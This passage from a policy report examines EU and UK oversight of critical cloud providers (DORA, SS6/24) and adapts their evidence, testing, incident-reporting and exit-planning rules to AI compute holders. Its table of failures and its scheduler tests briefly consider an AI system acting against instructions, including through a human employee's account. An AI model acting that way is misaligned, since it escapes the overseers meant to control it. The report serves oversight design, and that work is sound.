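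A compute regulator could combine the two systems by ordering a holder to close a dangerous account, as the UK regulators might, and charging a daily penalty until the holder obeyed, as the EU does for withheld information. The penalty would put pressure on the holder without interrupting anyone's access to compute, and would work equally well on a company without customers.

### What a compute overseer would need to see

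EU overseers can already demand a wide range of technical evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/295* (2025) lists data-centre locations, access controls, contracts with subcontractors and minutes of management meetings about relevant risks. It also lists extracts from monitoring systems and from the systems that serve financial customers. Most of this evidence would also be useful for overseeing a compute holder, but the list focuses on services to financial firms and does not mention how many AI chips a company has or what it runs on them for its own purposes.

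A compute overseer would first need an inventory of chips at each site, which it could check against purchase records and electricity use. For example, suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its job records show that 70,000 of them are busy. If the site draws as much power as 95,000 busy chips would need, inspectors should ask what the other 25,000 are doing. The explanation may be innocent, such as a fault in the records.

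The overseer would also need a list of every person and AI system that can start jobs, copy stored models or switch off monitoring. Inspectors could test the list by asking the holder to disable one account and then checking whether it still works at any site.

Internal workloads, the jobs a company runs for itself, would be the hardest part to check. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and can record which account started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The overseer could compare large jobs with the projects managers had approved, usually without reading customers' data or the models. But an insider could label a secret training run as routine maintenance, so inspectors would sometimes need to examine the programs and data behind a job.

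The table shows which evidence would help with each kind of failure, and what inspectors might still miss.

| Failure | Evidence to examine | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Power and cooling plans, update procedures, recovery plans | Weaknesses in equipment or software that several holders share |
| Intrusion | Administrator accounts, access records, protection of stored models | Activity that an intruder has deleted from the records |
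| Misuse by insiders or the owner | Chip inventory, electricity use, job records | Jobs with false labels, or sites the company has not declared |
| AI system acting against instructions | The system's permissions, the commands it issued, job records | Actions taken through a human employee's account |

An annual inspection would be too slow to stop most intrusions or an AI system that was already misusing chips. For those cases, the holder could continuously copy its access and job records to storage that its own staff and AI systems cannot alter. Inspectors could then compare what the holder shows them with what it recorded at the time. The copy would help only if the original records were accurate, so the overseer would also need to check how the holder collects the data.

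### Staff and fees

The EU runs its oversight with modest resources. The EBA's staffing plan for 2026 lists 225 staff, or 263 with several additional tasks, including DORA (EBA, 2025). Those tasks share the 38 extra posts, so probably far fewer than 38 are for DORA. National authorities also contribute people to the examination teams.

For 2026, ESMA (2026) budgeted about €3.1 million in fees from designated providers, compared with €11.5 million from credit rating agencies. If the other two ESAs each collected as much as ESMA, the total would be about €9.4 million, or slightly under €500,000 for each of the 19 providers. This is a rough estimate, since their actual budgets may differ.

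Providers pay the full cost of this oversight under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* (2024). Those on the first list initially paid equal shares. In later years, a provider's share depends on its EU revenue from technology services to financial firms, with a minimum of €50,000. Providers have a good reason to supply audited figures for that revenue, because otherwise the Lead Overseer uses a broader measure, which can be as broad as worldwide turnover.

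A compute overseer would probably need more people for each company. It might, for example, assign 15 specialists to each of eight holders and employ another 30 centrally. At €200,000 a year each, including equipment and travel, these 150 people would cost €30 million a year. If the eight holders together had 12 million H100-equivalents, an annual fee of €2.50 per H100-equivalent would cover this. Meta would pay about €5 million for its 2 million. If fees depended on revenue from customers, as they do under DORA, Meta would pay only the minimum.

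Finding staff would probably be harder than finding money. The overseer would need people who understand large AI clusters, cloud security and the behaviour of AI systems, and the companies it inspects compete for the same people. The EU partly solves its staffing problem by borrowing experts from national financial supervisors, but few of these experts are likely to have run an AI cluster.

Experienced teams would also reduce the burden on the companies. According to Alliancy, Orange set up a dedicated group of internal experts for its first audit and hired outside law firms. The company hopes future audits can take three to five months, now that the examiners know how it works. A compute overseer could gain the same advantage by keeping its inspectors with one company for several years, though it would have to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect.

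## Resilience testing and incident reporting

Inspectors cannot tell whether a provider's recovery plan works just by reading it, so both regimes require tests. Both also require reports when something fails, but they put these duties on different companies. In the EU, the financial firm tests its own systems and reports incidents to the authorities, while the Lead Overseer reviews how the provider handles its own tests and incidents. In the UK, the designated provider must run tests and report incidents.

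The UK arrangement is the better starting point for AI compute because a compute holder such as Meta has no outside compute customers to test its systems or report its failures. But both regimes focus mainly on whether services keep running and customers' data stays safe, so their tests could miss an insider's misuse of a cluster.

### Who tests what in the EU

The EU's DORA requires every financial firm except the very smallest to test all the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year. The tests range from automated scans for known weaknesses to rehearsals of a particular failure. A firm may use its own staff as testers if they are independent and have no conflict of interest. It must then fix any problems found and check that the fixes worked.

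A bank cannot switch off a cloud region as a test, so it depends on its contract with the provider for that part of resilience testing. If a service supports a critical function, the contract must oblige the provider to test its own contingency plans and warn the bank of anything that could seriously affect the service. The provider must also help the bank during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand.

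The Lead Overseer assesses the provider's tests and how promptly the provider detects incidents and tells its customers about them, and can demand the provider's internal incident reports. DORA's reporting deadlines apply only to financial firms. A cloud provider's deadlines come from the EU's general cybersecurity law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS 2. The provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, but these go to national cybersecurity bodies, not to the Lead Overseer.

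### Simulated attacks on live systems

Articles 26 and 27 of DORA require some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which skilled testers attack their live systems with the methods of real criminals or hostile states. These tests cover the whole firm, including staff who might be tricked into giving away a password, whereas an ordinary penetration test often looks for weaknesses in one system.

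The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how authorities choose which firms must run a resilience test. They start with banks, payment companies, insurers, exchanges and similar firms that meet numerical criteria, and may excuse those for which the test isn't justified. They can add other kinds of firm if the risk is high enough. A chosen firm must run a test at least every three years, unless its authority asks for a different frequency.

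A small control team inside the firm organises the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems, who would be unusually alert if they expected an attack. An outside company typically spends about four weeks studying the firm's likely attackers and its exposed points. The testers then have at least 12 weeks to break in, move from system to system and reach agreed targets. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a login so they can try the next layer of defence. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together.

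The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The authority certifies that the firm ran the test properly, not that the firm is secure. With the authority's approval, a firm may use its own staff as testers, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. At one test every three years, it could go nine years between tests by outsiders. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outsiders.

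If a critical function runs in the cloud, the test may include the provider's systems, and the bank's contract must require the provider to cooperate. Other customers share those systems, so a test for one bank could slow a hospital's access to its records or expose a retailer's data.

DORA allows pooled testing, in which the provider hires an outside tester, one bank directs the work, and the test counts for every bank that takes part. If forty banks use the same provider and each needs a test every three years, separate tests would mean more than one a month for the provider. Pooling the banks in groups of ten would reduce that to four tests in three years. Each bank remains responsible for meeting its own obligations.

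### When an EU financial firm must report

Financial firms record all technology incidents but have to report only major ones. Article 18 of DORA lists what they must consider when deciding whether an incident is major, including the number of customers and transactions affected, how long it lasted, the countries involved, any loss of data and the cost.

A separate Commission rule, Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, turns this list into thresholds. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of them. They include:

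- more than 10% of the service's customers, or more than 100,000 customers, affected;
- more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical or important function;
- effects in at least two member states;
- costs above €100,000.

A successful break-in that could lead to data loss is enough on its own if it affects a critical service.

The firm then owes its national authority three reports. The table gives the deadlines from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

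| Report | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | What happened, how the firm found out, which countries are affected |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification, with an update once normal work resumes | Which systems and business areas are affected, any attacker's methods, temporary fixes |
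| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Root cause, repairs, costs and losses |

If a firm takes more than 24 hours to recognise that an incident is major, it has four hours from then to send its first report. This is fair to a firm facing a confusing fault, but slow classification delays the first warning. When a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, some firms can wait until noon on the next working day. Banks, exchanges and clearing houses cannot do this for the first two reports.

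The national authority passes the details to the European Supervisory Authorities and other bodies that need them. Firms may also choose to report a serious cyber threat that has not yet caused an incident.

A company may have to report the same incident under several EU laws. DORA required the European Supervisory Authorities to study, by January 2025, a single EU hub for financial firms' incident reports. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a broader single reporting channel in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament and the member states must adopt the proposal before the channel can open. Until it opens, financial firms continue to report to their national authorities.

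### What the UK requires of the provider

The UK duties come from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024), and the other two regulators have matching rules. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), the three regulators' joint statement SS6/24, explains how they expect providers to comply. The last column of the table applies the deadlines to the four companies whose designation took effect on 13 July 2026.

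| Duty | First due after designation | Afterwards | First four providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 3 months | Every year | 13 October 2026 |
| Map of dependencies | 12 months | Regular updates | 13 July 2027 |
| Scenario tests | 12 months | At least once a year | 13 July 2027 |
| Incident playbook | 12 months | Keep in use and review regularly | 13 July 2027 |
| Playbook exercise with customers | 12 months | At least every two years | 13 July 2027 |

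The rules require only "regular" scenario tests. The yearly minimum and the 12-month timing for the first test come from SS6/24. Binding rules set the other intervals in the table.

The map lists the people, subcontractors and technology behind each important service and shows how they depend on one another. It should identify potential single points of failure, and SS6/24 suggests including cooling, energy supply and any AI models the service uses.

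For each important service, the provider sets a maximum tolerable level of disruption, which must include a time limit. It then tests whether it can stay within that level in scenarios involving a severe but plausible failure. The provider has to assume that the failure has already happened, however unlikely it seems. Over time, the scenarios should cover the loss of a subcontractor, a building, key staff, power or important technology, as well as damage to data by a malicious insider. The regulators can also ask the provider to test a scenario they choose.

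A provider could make its tests easy by setting a generous limit. The regulators reduce this risk by requiring the provider to share the limit and the test results with its financial customers. A bank that needs its payments restored within two hours would then notice if the provider's limit was eight hours.

The incident playbook sets out who does what in an emergency and how the provider will keep customers and regulators informed. The provider tests the playbook in an exercise, acting out an incident with a representative sample of its financial customers. Customers do not have to take part, although the regulators say it is in their interest. The provider must report the results as soon as practicable, and under SS6/24 it should also give an update on any changes to the playbook within six months of the exercise.

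In its self-assessment, the provider explains how well it meets the rules, including where it falls short. The regulators ask for frankness and warn against too much "good news culture". They also note that a certificate may confirm that a recovery plan exists without showing how the provider would cope with a particular disaster.

The provider must report any incident that seriously disrupts an important service or may seriously harm its financial customers' data or other assets. Disruption beyond the tolerable limit always counts as serious. The provider must send an initial report "as soon as is practicable" and updates after any significant change. The regulators normally expect the final report within 30 working days of the incident's end. Every report goes to both the regulators and the affected financial firms.

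Under the UK's flexible timing, two providers with the same fault could send their first reports ten hours apart, and each could argue that it had acted as soon as was practicable. SS6/24 tells providers to put speed before detail in the first report, but a fixed outer limit like the EU's would be easier to enforce.

UK financial firms have their own reporting duties, which regulators revised in March 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) gives firms clearer guidance on reporting thresholds. The authority had proposed to base these on threats to financial stability, a firm's soundness and insurance policyholders. *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*, a briefing on the FCA's part of the changes, explains that about 90% of the firms regulated only by the FCA will follow a simpler standard procedure.

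### A 24-hour login failure

Suppose a designated provider has a cloud region (a group of data centres) near Dublin. The region's identity service, the software that checks who may use which machines, fails at 09:00 on Tuesday 7 September 2027. The machines keep running, but staff and programs that need a new login cannot reach them. A bank in Dublin and a bank in London both lose their payment systems until 09:00 on Wednesday.

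Under DORA, the Dublin bank would have tested its payment systems within the past year, and it might have rehearsed losing the provider. It might also have run a threat-led test in which the attackers stole an administrator's password. That test could show how a criminal might shut down the identity service, but not how the bank would manage for a day without it. The provider would have tested its own contingency plans, as its contract requires, and the Lead Overseer might have reviewed them.

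Under the UK regime, the provider's map should already have shown that many other services depend on the identity service. If the provider had then chosen to test the loss of this service, it could have checked whether another region had room for the extra traffic and whether engineers could still get access to make repairs. The playbook exercise might have revealed a simpler problem, that customers cannot read the provider's incident updates during a login outage if they must log in to see them.

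The table shows who would report what if the provider had set a four-hour limit for this service and the Dublin bank noticed the fault at 09:10.

| Time | Dublin bank, under DORA | Provider, under the UK regime |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | Hears from the provider, as its contract requires | Sends an initial report to the UK regulators and the London bank |
| Tuesday 11:30 | Classifies the incident as major | |
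| Tuesday 13:00 | | Exceeds its four-hour limit and sends an update |
| Tuesday 15:30 | Deadline for the initial notification | |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Resumes normal work and sends its intermediate report later that day | Reports that the service is back |
| Friday 8 October | Deadline for the final report | |
| Wednesday 20 October | | Final report normally due |

The 10:00 report is an assumption, since UK rules set no hour. The provider has reason to report before the outage exceeds its own limit at 13:00, because SS6/24 also tells it to consider whether an incident needs urgent attention from specialists or senior managers, and a region-wide login failure clearly does. The London bank would separately check whether it had to report to its own regulators.

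If forty EU banks used the region, their authorities could receive forty accounts of the same fault, although one report can cover several firms. None of these would necessarily come from the engineers repairing it, and the provider's own report under NIS 2 would go to a cybersecurity body. The UK regulators would receive one account from the provider, with a list of the financial firms affected. The provider's account makes a common cause easier to identify, while the banks' reports better show the harm to customers. A compute regulator would want the holder to explain the fault and the developers to report which of their services had stopped.

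The earlier tests could have shortened this outage considerably, for instance by prompting the provider to create emergency accounts that don't depend on the identity service. Reports would have made little difference to its length.

### Three tests for a compute holder

A compute regulator could adapt the UK scenario test to the loss of a whole cluster. Suppose a developer serves customers from three sites with 100,000 chips each and needs 210,000 chips at peak. If one site fails, the remaining 200,000 chips can handle about 95% of peak demand. The developer might cover the rest with chips freed by pausing a training run elsewhere.

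The test should actually move some of that work, because the software may not run properly on the other chips. The holder should also help the developer restart a training run from a saved copy at a different site. If the only recent copy was in the failed building, the developer could lose far more than a few hours of progress. Several developers that rent from the same holder should take part together, as banks do in a pooled test, to find out whether they are all relying on the same spare capacity.

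The scheduler that assigns jobs to chips needs a test more like DORA's simulated attacks. Testers could start with an ordinary engineer's login and try to gain control of the scheduler. They would aim to start a harmless job at every site, copy a dummy file stored beside a model's weights, and switch off monitoring. At a holder with five sites of 80,000 chips each, this would show whether one stolen login gave access to 80,000 chips or to all 400,000. Testers could repeat the exercise with the permissions of an AI system that helps run the cluster.

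A mistake during such a test on live machines could interrupt a training run that had cost millions of dollars, so the control team would need to cap the number of chips involved and be able to stop the test immediately. Experience with pooled tests under DORA would help where customers share the machines.

Three years between tests would be too long for a fast-growing holder. If its compute tripled every year, it would have 27 times as much after three years, and the machines present at the first test would make up less than 4% of the total. Yearly tests would be more useful, with an extra one whenever the holder replaced its scheduler.

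An unauthorised internal workload is harder to test for because the people who should detect it might be involved. With the agreement of two or three senior people, the overseer could, for example, have a harmless program run on 2,000 chips for ten days, labelled as routine maintenance, to see whether the holder's staff notice and how long they take.

Checking jobs at random would be a weak alternative. If one of 1,000 large jobs were disguised and inspectors checked 50, they would have only a 5% chance of finding it. They would do better to start with jobs whose size or running time did not match their label.

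A planted job would test the company's defences against a dishonest employee, but not against dishonest leaders. The overseer would still need independent evidence, such as electricity use, to address that risk.

A continuity test would find only some of these problems, as the table shows.

| Failure | Would a continuity test find it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a cluster | Yes, if the holder really moves work to another site | A joint exercise with the developers that share spare capacity |
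| Compromised scheduler | Only if the attacker stops or slows the service | A simulated attack that measures how many chips the testers can reach |
| Unauthorised internal workload | Usually not, because customers' work continues as normal | A planted job, and independent checks of chips and electricity |

A continuity test might find a hidden workload by accident. If the holder tried to move customers to its spare chips and found them busy, someone would have to explain why. But an insider who knew the date of the test could stop the workload the day before, so unannounced tests would be more likely to find it.

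The UK scenarios include malicious insiders, but the main measure of success is whether the provider can keep its service within the tolerable limit. A compute holder should also set a limit on how long an unauthorised user could control its chips. If that limit were one hour and testers controlled the scheduler undetected for three days, the test would have revealed a serious failure, even if no customer had lost service.

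### Reports on near misses and internal use

Compute regulators can copy less from the financial rules on near misses. UK providers do not have to file separate reports on events that caused no serious harm, although they should warn the regulators if harm is very likely to follow soon. Providers include combined figures on near misses in their self-assessments. In the EU, reporting a threat that has not yet caused an incident is voluntary.

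This is reasonable for outages, which are usually obvious and do limited damage if the provider ends them quickly. Model theft is different because the owner cannot get the model back, so regulators need to learn from attempts that nearly succeeded. Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's password and tries to copy a model, but a rule requiring a second person's approval stops the transfer. The customer would see no failure, even though that rule was the last safeguard against the theft.

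Reporting every blocked login would overwhelm the regulator with trivial events, so a workable rule would cover cases in which only one safeguard prevented serious harm. Holders could report most of these cases monthly, but would report at once if an intruder might still have access.

The UK duty covers services to financial firms and the assets those firms entrust to the provider, so a hidden job on a company's own research cluster would normally fall outside it. A compute regime would also need explicit rules for incidents involving the holder's own machines and models, whether or not they affected a customer. The table suggests triggers for a compute holder's reports. The numbers are only illustrative, and "chips" means H100-equivalents.

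| Event | Trigger | First report |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | 10,000 chips unavailable for two hours | Within 4 hours of reaching the trigger |
| Loss of control | An unauthorised person or AI system can start jobs on 1,000 chips, copy a model's weights or switch off monitoring | Within 4 hours of confirmation, and no later than 24 hours after the first evidence |
| Unauthorised internal workload | 1,000 chips for 24 hours outside the purposes the company has declared | Within 24 hours of discovery |
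| Near miss | Only one safeguard prevented a loss of control | Monthly, or at once if the danger continues |

An insider could try to stay below the limit by splitting one job into twenty jobs of 900 chips each. The holder should therefore add together jobs that share an account, a program or a purpose.

The trigger for internal workloads is based on declared purposes because approval by managers would be too weak a test. If the company's leaders ordered a secret project, the job would be authorised in the company's own records. The company would therefore first give the overseer a list of its main uses of compute, and would have to report any large job outside that list, whoever had approved it. Leaders who wanted to hide the project would not report it, so employees would need a protected way to contact the overseer directly.

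The UK practice of giving regulators more detail than customers would be useful here. A developer needs to know quickly if an intruder may have reached its model, but a full description of the weakness could help other attackers before the holder repairs it. The overseer could privately warn other holders that use the same scheduler software, so they could fix the weakness before someone exploited it.

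## Exit planning and the ability to switch provider

If a provider cannot recover from a failure, or a customer no longer trusts it, the customer has to move its work elsewhere. Both regimes require financial firms to have exit plans and designated providers to help make those plans workable. Very few cloud customers ever change provider, so there is little evidence of how the plans would perform in an emergency. AI developers would also face a shortage of chips. A developer could copy a model to another provider within hours, but might wait months for enough chips to replace a large cluster.

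### What a bank must prepare

Article 29 of the EU's DORA requires a bank to assess certain risks before it signs a contract for a critical or important function. The bank must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether it already relies on the same provider, or a closely connected one, for other critical services. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a second provider, and consider how quickly it could recover its data if the provider went bankrupt.

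The bank may still sign even if it finds that the provider would be hard to replace, because Article 29 sets no limit on concentration. The assessment covers only the bank's own dependence, not the whole sector's.

Article 28(8) of DORA requires exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. A bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back to its own machines. The plan must be "sufficiently tested", but DORA does not define how much testing is sufficient.

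The contract has to make leaving legally possible. Article 28(7) lists four situations in which the bank must be able to end it:

- the provider seriously breaches the law or the contract;
- the bank's monitoring reveals circumstances that could affect the service;
- the provider shows weaknesses in managing technology risk, especially in protecting data;
- the arrangement prevents the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

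Under Article 30, the contract must also require the provider to return the bank's data in an easily accessible format, even if the provider is insolvent. For critical services, the contract must set a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves. The period has to suit the complexity of the service, so a payment system would need longer than a document archive.

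### What the provider must do

A bank with a good exit plan may still be unable to switch provider if its software works on only one cloud. For example, it might be able to export its customer records but not move the program that calculates interest, because that program depends on a database that only its current provider offers. DORA requires the Lead Overseer to assess the portability of both data and applications, and whether the provider's services can work with those of other companies. If the Lead Overseer finds a problem, it can only recommend a change.

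A binding UK rule requires a designated provider to have arrangements for ending each important service in an orderly way, transferring it to someone else where necessary, and returning customers' data and other assets. In SS6/24, the Bank of England (2024) and the other two regulators say that the provider should share its termination plans with customers, who can use them in their own exit plans. The provider should also give customers reasonable support while they move and not create undue barriers to moving.

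These duties do not require the provider to hand over its own technology beyond what an orderly transition needs, or to decrypt data if only the bank has the keys. In an insolvency, the court-appointed administrator can ask the regulators to waive the rule, so the regulators expect the provider to make its arrangements while it is still financially healthy.

### Planned and stressed exits

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) distinguishes planned exits from stressed exits in its outsourcing guidance. A bank makes a planned exit for commercial, performance or strategic reasons, such as a price rise. It can use the transition period, call on the old provider's engineers and move one system at a time. A stressed exit follows the provider's failure or insolvency, and the bank may then have no time for a gradual move and no help from the provider.

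The PRA focuses on stressed exits, which it treats as a last resort after other continuity measures have failed. It does not prescribe a method, so a bank may move to a backup provider, bring the work in-house or find a temporary arrangement that keeps the service going. One example is escrow, in which an independent party holds material such as software code and releases it if the provider fails.

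In its draft cloud guide, the European Central Bank (ECB) expected banks to prepare for a worst case in which they had to leave a provider without its cooperation. One consultation response published by the ECB proposed planning for "severe but plausible" scenarios instead. This objection is reasonable for disasters that would disable several clouds at once, since few banks could afford to prepare for them. It is weaker for the sudden loss of one provider, which is the main reason to have a stressed exit plan. The final guide describes good practices and is not legally binding, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes final guide on outsourcing cloud services* (2025).

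### Backups, portable software and second clouds

Banks can prepare for an exit in several ways, and each creates costs and new weaknesses. The PRA says no single approach is best for every firm, although it may expect a large bank that runs its core systems in the cloud to choose one of the most resilient options.

| Option | Main costs | What could newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies outside the provider | Storage, and regular checks that the copies match | Thieves have a second copy to steal, or the copy turns out to be out of date |
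| Software that runs on several clouds | Engineers' time, and giving up features that only one cloud offers | A fault in the shared software affects every cloud |
| Running on two clouds at once | Spare capacity on both, and staff who know both | The system that divides work between the clouds fails and stops both |

Backups are the cheapest option, but they only protect the data. A bank still needs machines and working software before it can take payments again. Using several of one provider's data centres does not help if a login failure affects them all.

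Running on two clouds gives the fastest recovery, but only if each can handle the full workload. Suppose a bank needs 100 servers at its busiest time. If it runs 50 on each cloud and one cloud fails, it has half of what it needs. To maintain full service, it must be able to use 100 on each, or 200 in total. With three clouds, it would need 50 on each, or 150 in total, but its engineers would have to maintain a third version of the system.

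### Evidence on switching

*Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the result of a nearly two-year investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Using several clouds is more common, especially among large customers, but customers that do so usually spend most of their money with one provider.

Many banks' second cloud providers probably could not take over in an emergency. If a bank runs 90% of its work on one cloud and 10% on another, and the first fails, the second would have to handle ten times its usual load from that bank.

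Many customers may stay with their provider because they are satisfied, so a low switching rate does not prove that they cannot leave. The CMA's figure also covers customers of all kinds and mostly reflects choices made in normal conditions. But the CMA found that customers face barriers to switching, and that many think moving is not worth it. One barrier is egress fees, which providers charge for transferring data out of their clouds. Another is that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so customers who move have to adapt their software and retrain their staff.

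The effect of egress fees is hard to measure because a customer who stays with a provider to avoid a fee never pays it. The CMA therefore warns in *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* that actual spending on these fees understates how large they could be. It also collected customers' opinions, and reasoned in *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* that customers who had considered switching were likely to be better informed, so their views might deserve more weight.

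Egress fees may matter less than the technical work of switching. DIGIT reports that the fees were not among customers' main concerns in the CMA's research, and that switching took IT staff away from their main work. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical barriers were the most important obstacle, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. OVHcloud competes with the largest providers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its view fits the customer research.

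There is less evidence on banks' exit plans. Finextra's *ECB to focus attention on bank outsourcing* quotes the ECB's call for banks to update their continuity plans regularly and have adequate exit strategies. This implies that some banks fell short, but does not show how many. In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for the failure of a company that administered their policies. Good practices included estimating how long a move would take, checking whether the insurer would need more staff, and testing the main assumptions. These are signs of a careful plan, but they do not show that any insurer could have completed the move in time.

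### New rights to switch

The EU has made planned exits easier through the Data Act, which covers cloud customers in every sector. It limits the notice a customer must give before starting to switch to two months. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transition and must keep the service running during that time. If the provider can show that this is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months. A planned exit could take about three months, or nine in difficult cases. The customer can also extend the transition once if it needs longer.

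The Data Act bans charges for switching from 12 January 2027 and limits them to the provider's direct costs before then. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* records that some providers have already introduced free data transfers for departing customers in response to the Act.

Customers who rent basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, also have a right to the old provider's help in making their systems work comparably well at the new one, but it does not have to develop new technology or share its trade secrets. The bans and technical duties are weaker for services custom-built for one customer.

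In the UK, Amazon and Microsoft made voluntary commitments on egress fees and on using several clouds together. According to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*, the CMA accepted these instead of opening a formal investigation into the companies' market power in cloud services, and planned to review progress after six months. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that both companies extended free transfers to UK customers who move a single service and leave the rest in place. This would help a bank build up a second cloud gradually.

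All these changes help more with a planned exit than a stressed one. Two months' notice doesn't help a customer whose provider has already failed, and neither the Data Act nor the UK commitments require other providers to keep machines free for customers who need to switch.

### What a developer would have to move

An exit plan for frontier compute would mainly make outages shorter. It could also help a developer leave a provider whose security had failed or whose owner had misused its machines, but it could not undo the theft of a model. The Data Act requires contracts to guarantee that the old provider erases a departing customer's data, but a dishonest owner could secretly keep a copy.

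Evidence from ordinary cloud customers applies only loosely to AI compute. The CMA found that a small number of customers, mostly AI developers, rented AI chips, and that other cloud infrastructure was not a substitute for those chips. These developers have skilled engineers and strong reasons to seek capacity wherever it is available, so they may switch more readily than a typical business. But they also need far more machines at once, which could make switching harder.

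A developer that moves has three separate tasks:

- **Moving the data.** It needs the model's weights, its training data and, for an interrupted training run, a recent saved copy.
- **Adapting the software.** Moving to the same type of chip may only require setting up the new site and checking that everything works. A different type can require engineers to rewrite the code that divides a model among thousands of chips, then test whether the model still performs correctly.
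- **Finding the chips.** Training needs large blocks of chips with fast connections between them. A finished model can answer customers from several smaller sites, so the developer can restore that service sooner.

DORA's rules on returning data and the Data Act's rules on switching mostly help with the first two. The third takes longest in the following example.

### A developer loses 100,000 chips

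Suppose a fire destroys a cluster of 100,000 chips that a developer rents. The developer has up-to-date copies of everything elsewhere, and all its other chips are busy. Nobody publishes a reliable count of idle AI chips, so the example uses these assumptions:

- The rental market has 2 million chips of the right type, about an eighth of all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, counted in H100-equivalents.
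- Of these, 3% are idle, and half of the idle chips are in blocks large enough to use.
- Another 15,000 suitable chips become available each month, and the developer gets all of them.
- The software takes two weeks to set up at a new site.
- The developer has to move 1,000 terabytes of data, including a 50-terabyte saved copy of its training run, over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second.

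At 12.5 gigabytes a second, the connection transfers the saved copy in a little over an hour and all the data in about 22 hours. Even at a tenth of that speed, transferring all the data would take nine days.

Finding chips takes much longer. The market has 60,000 idle chips, of which 30,000 are usable, so the developer is still 70,000 short. At 15,000 a month, finding the rest takes another 4.7 months. The table shows how the result depends on the share of idle chips.

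| Idle share of the market | Usable immediately | Still missing | Time to replace the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 6 months |
| 3% | 30,000 | 70,000 | 4.7 months |
| 10% | 100,000 | None | 2 weeks |

If 10% of the market were idle, setting up the software would be the slowest part of recovery. Data transfer does not determine the recovery time in any of the three cases.

Egress fees would be equally unimportant. At an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte, the transfer would cost $50,000, which is what the developer would pay for 15 minutes' use of the lost cluster if chips rent for $2 an hour each. Abolishing the fees would do almost nothing for this developer, though it may help a small business.

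Better portability would help mainly by letting the developer look for chips in more places. If its software already ran on a second type of chip with an equally large rental market, it could find 60,000 usable chips immediately and the other 40,000 over the next 2.7 months, even without counting any new supply of the second type. If it started rewriting its software only after the fire, it might lose much of this advantage.

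Recovery would be much slower if two developers lost clusters of this size at the same time. They would need 200,000 chips between them but would be competing for the same 30,000 available, so replacing both clusters would take more than 11 months. Like the forty banks' plans to move to provider B, each developer's exit plan would rely on spare capacity that others also needed.

A developer might be able to keep serving customers during that time. A company with 1.2 million chips would lose about 8% of them with the cluster, and it could pause research elsewhere to free up chips for customers. Its exit plan should therefore set out which work stops first. A smaller developer that rented all its compute from one site would have no other chips to free up.

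### Reserved capacity

If spare chips determine how long recovery takes, a developer could pay a second provider to hold some in reserve, preferably at a site with a different power supply and management software. The contract could set a time limit for making the chips available, and the two companies could test the arrangement by moving real work to that site.

At $2 per chip per hour, a reserve of 100,000 chips would cost about $1.75 billion a year, and leaving them idle would waste scarce equipment. The provider can reduce this cost by renting the reserve to customers who agree to leave at short notice, such as researchers whose training runs can restart from a saved copy. If those customers paid 60% of the normal price, the reserve would cost the developer about $700 million a year. The developer could also reserve only enough chips to keep its most important services running. A reserve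 of 20,000 chips on the same terms would cost about $140 million a year.

A provider might promise the same reserve chips to several developers, expecting that they will rarely need them at the same time. This would make the reserve cheaper, but there would be too few chips if a common-cause failure hit several of those developers at once. The regulator could detect such overbooking if its register of compute contracts included reservations. UK regulators already ask designated providers to consider whether their backup sites could cope with a sudden rise in demand, and a compute regulator could require holders of reserve capacity to demonstrate that they could cope with one.

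### Mutual aid

Developers could instead agree to share chips in an emergency, so that no company would have to buy backup equipment. If four companies each had a million chips and promised 2.5% of them, they could replace a fifth company's lost cluster of 100,000.

In its 2019 review, the PRA identified as good practice insurers' proposals to act together if a company that served several of them failed. This is a modest precedent for AI compute, because the insurers would have shared the work of keeping policy administration going, which is easier than giving scarce machines to a competitor.

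Rivalry is the main reason to doubt that mutual aid would work for compute. A company might find reasons not to help a competitor recover, and the competitor would hesitate to put its model on a rival's machines. A binding contract could address the reluctance to help by fixing the price, the conditions for help and a penalty for refusing. To avoid either developer having to host the other's model, the helper could give up chips it rents from an independent cloud company. Competition authorities might want to examine such an agreement, since rivals would learn a good deal about one another's capacity.

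Mutual aid would still be least reliable when several companies failed together. If a fault in shared software stopped three of the five companies, the other two could supply only 50,000 chips under the same promises, while those three might need several hundred thousand.

### Public reserves

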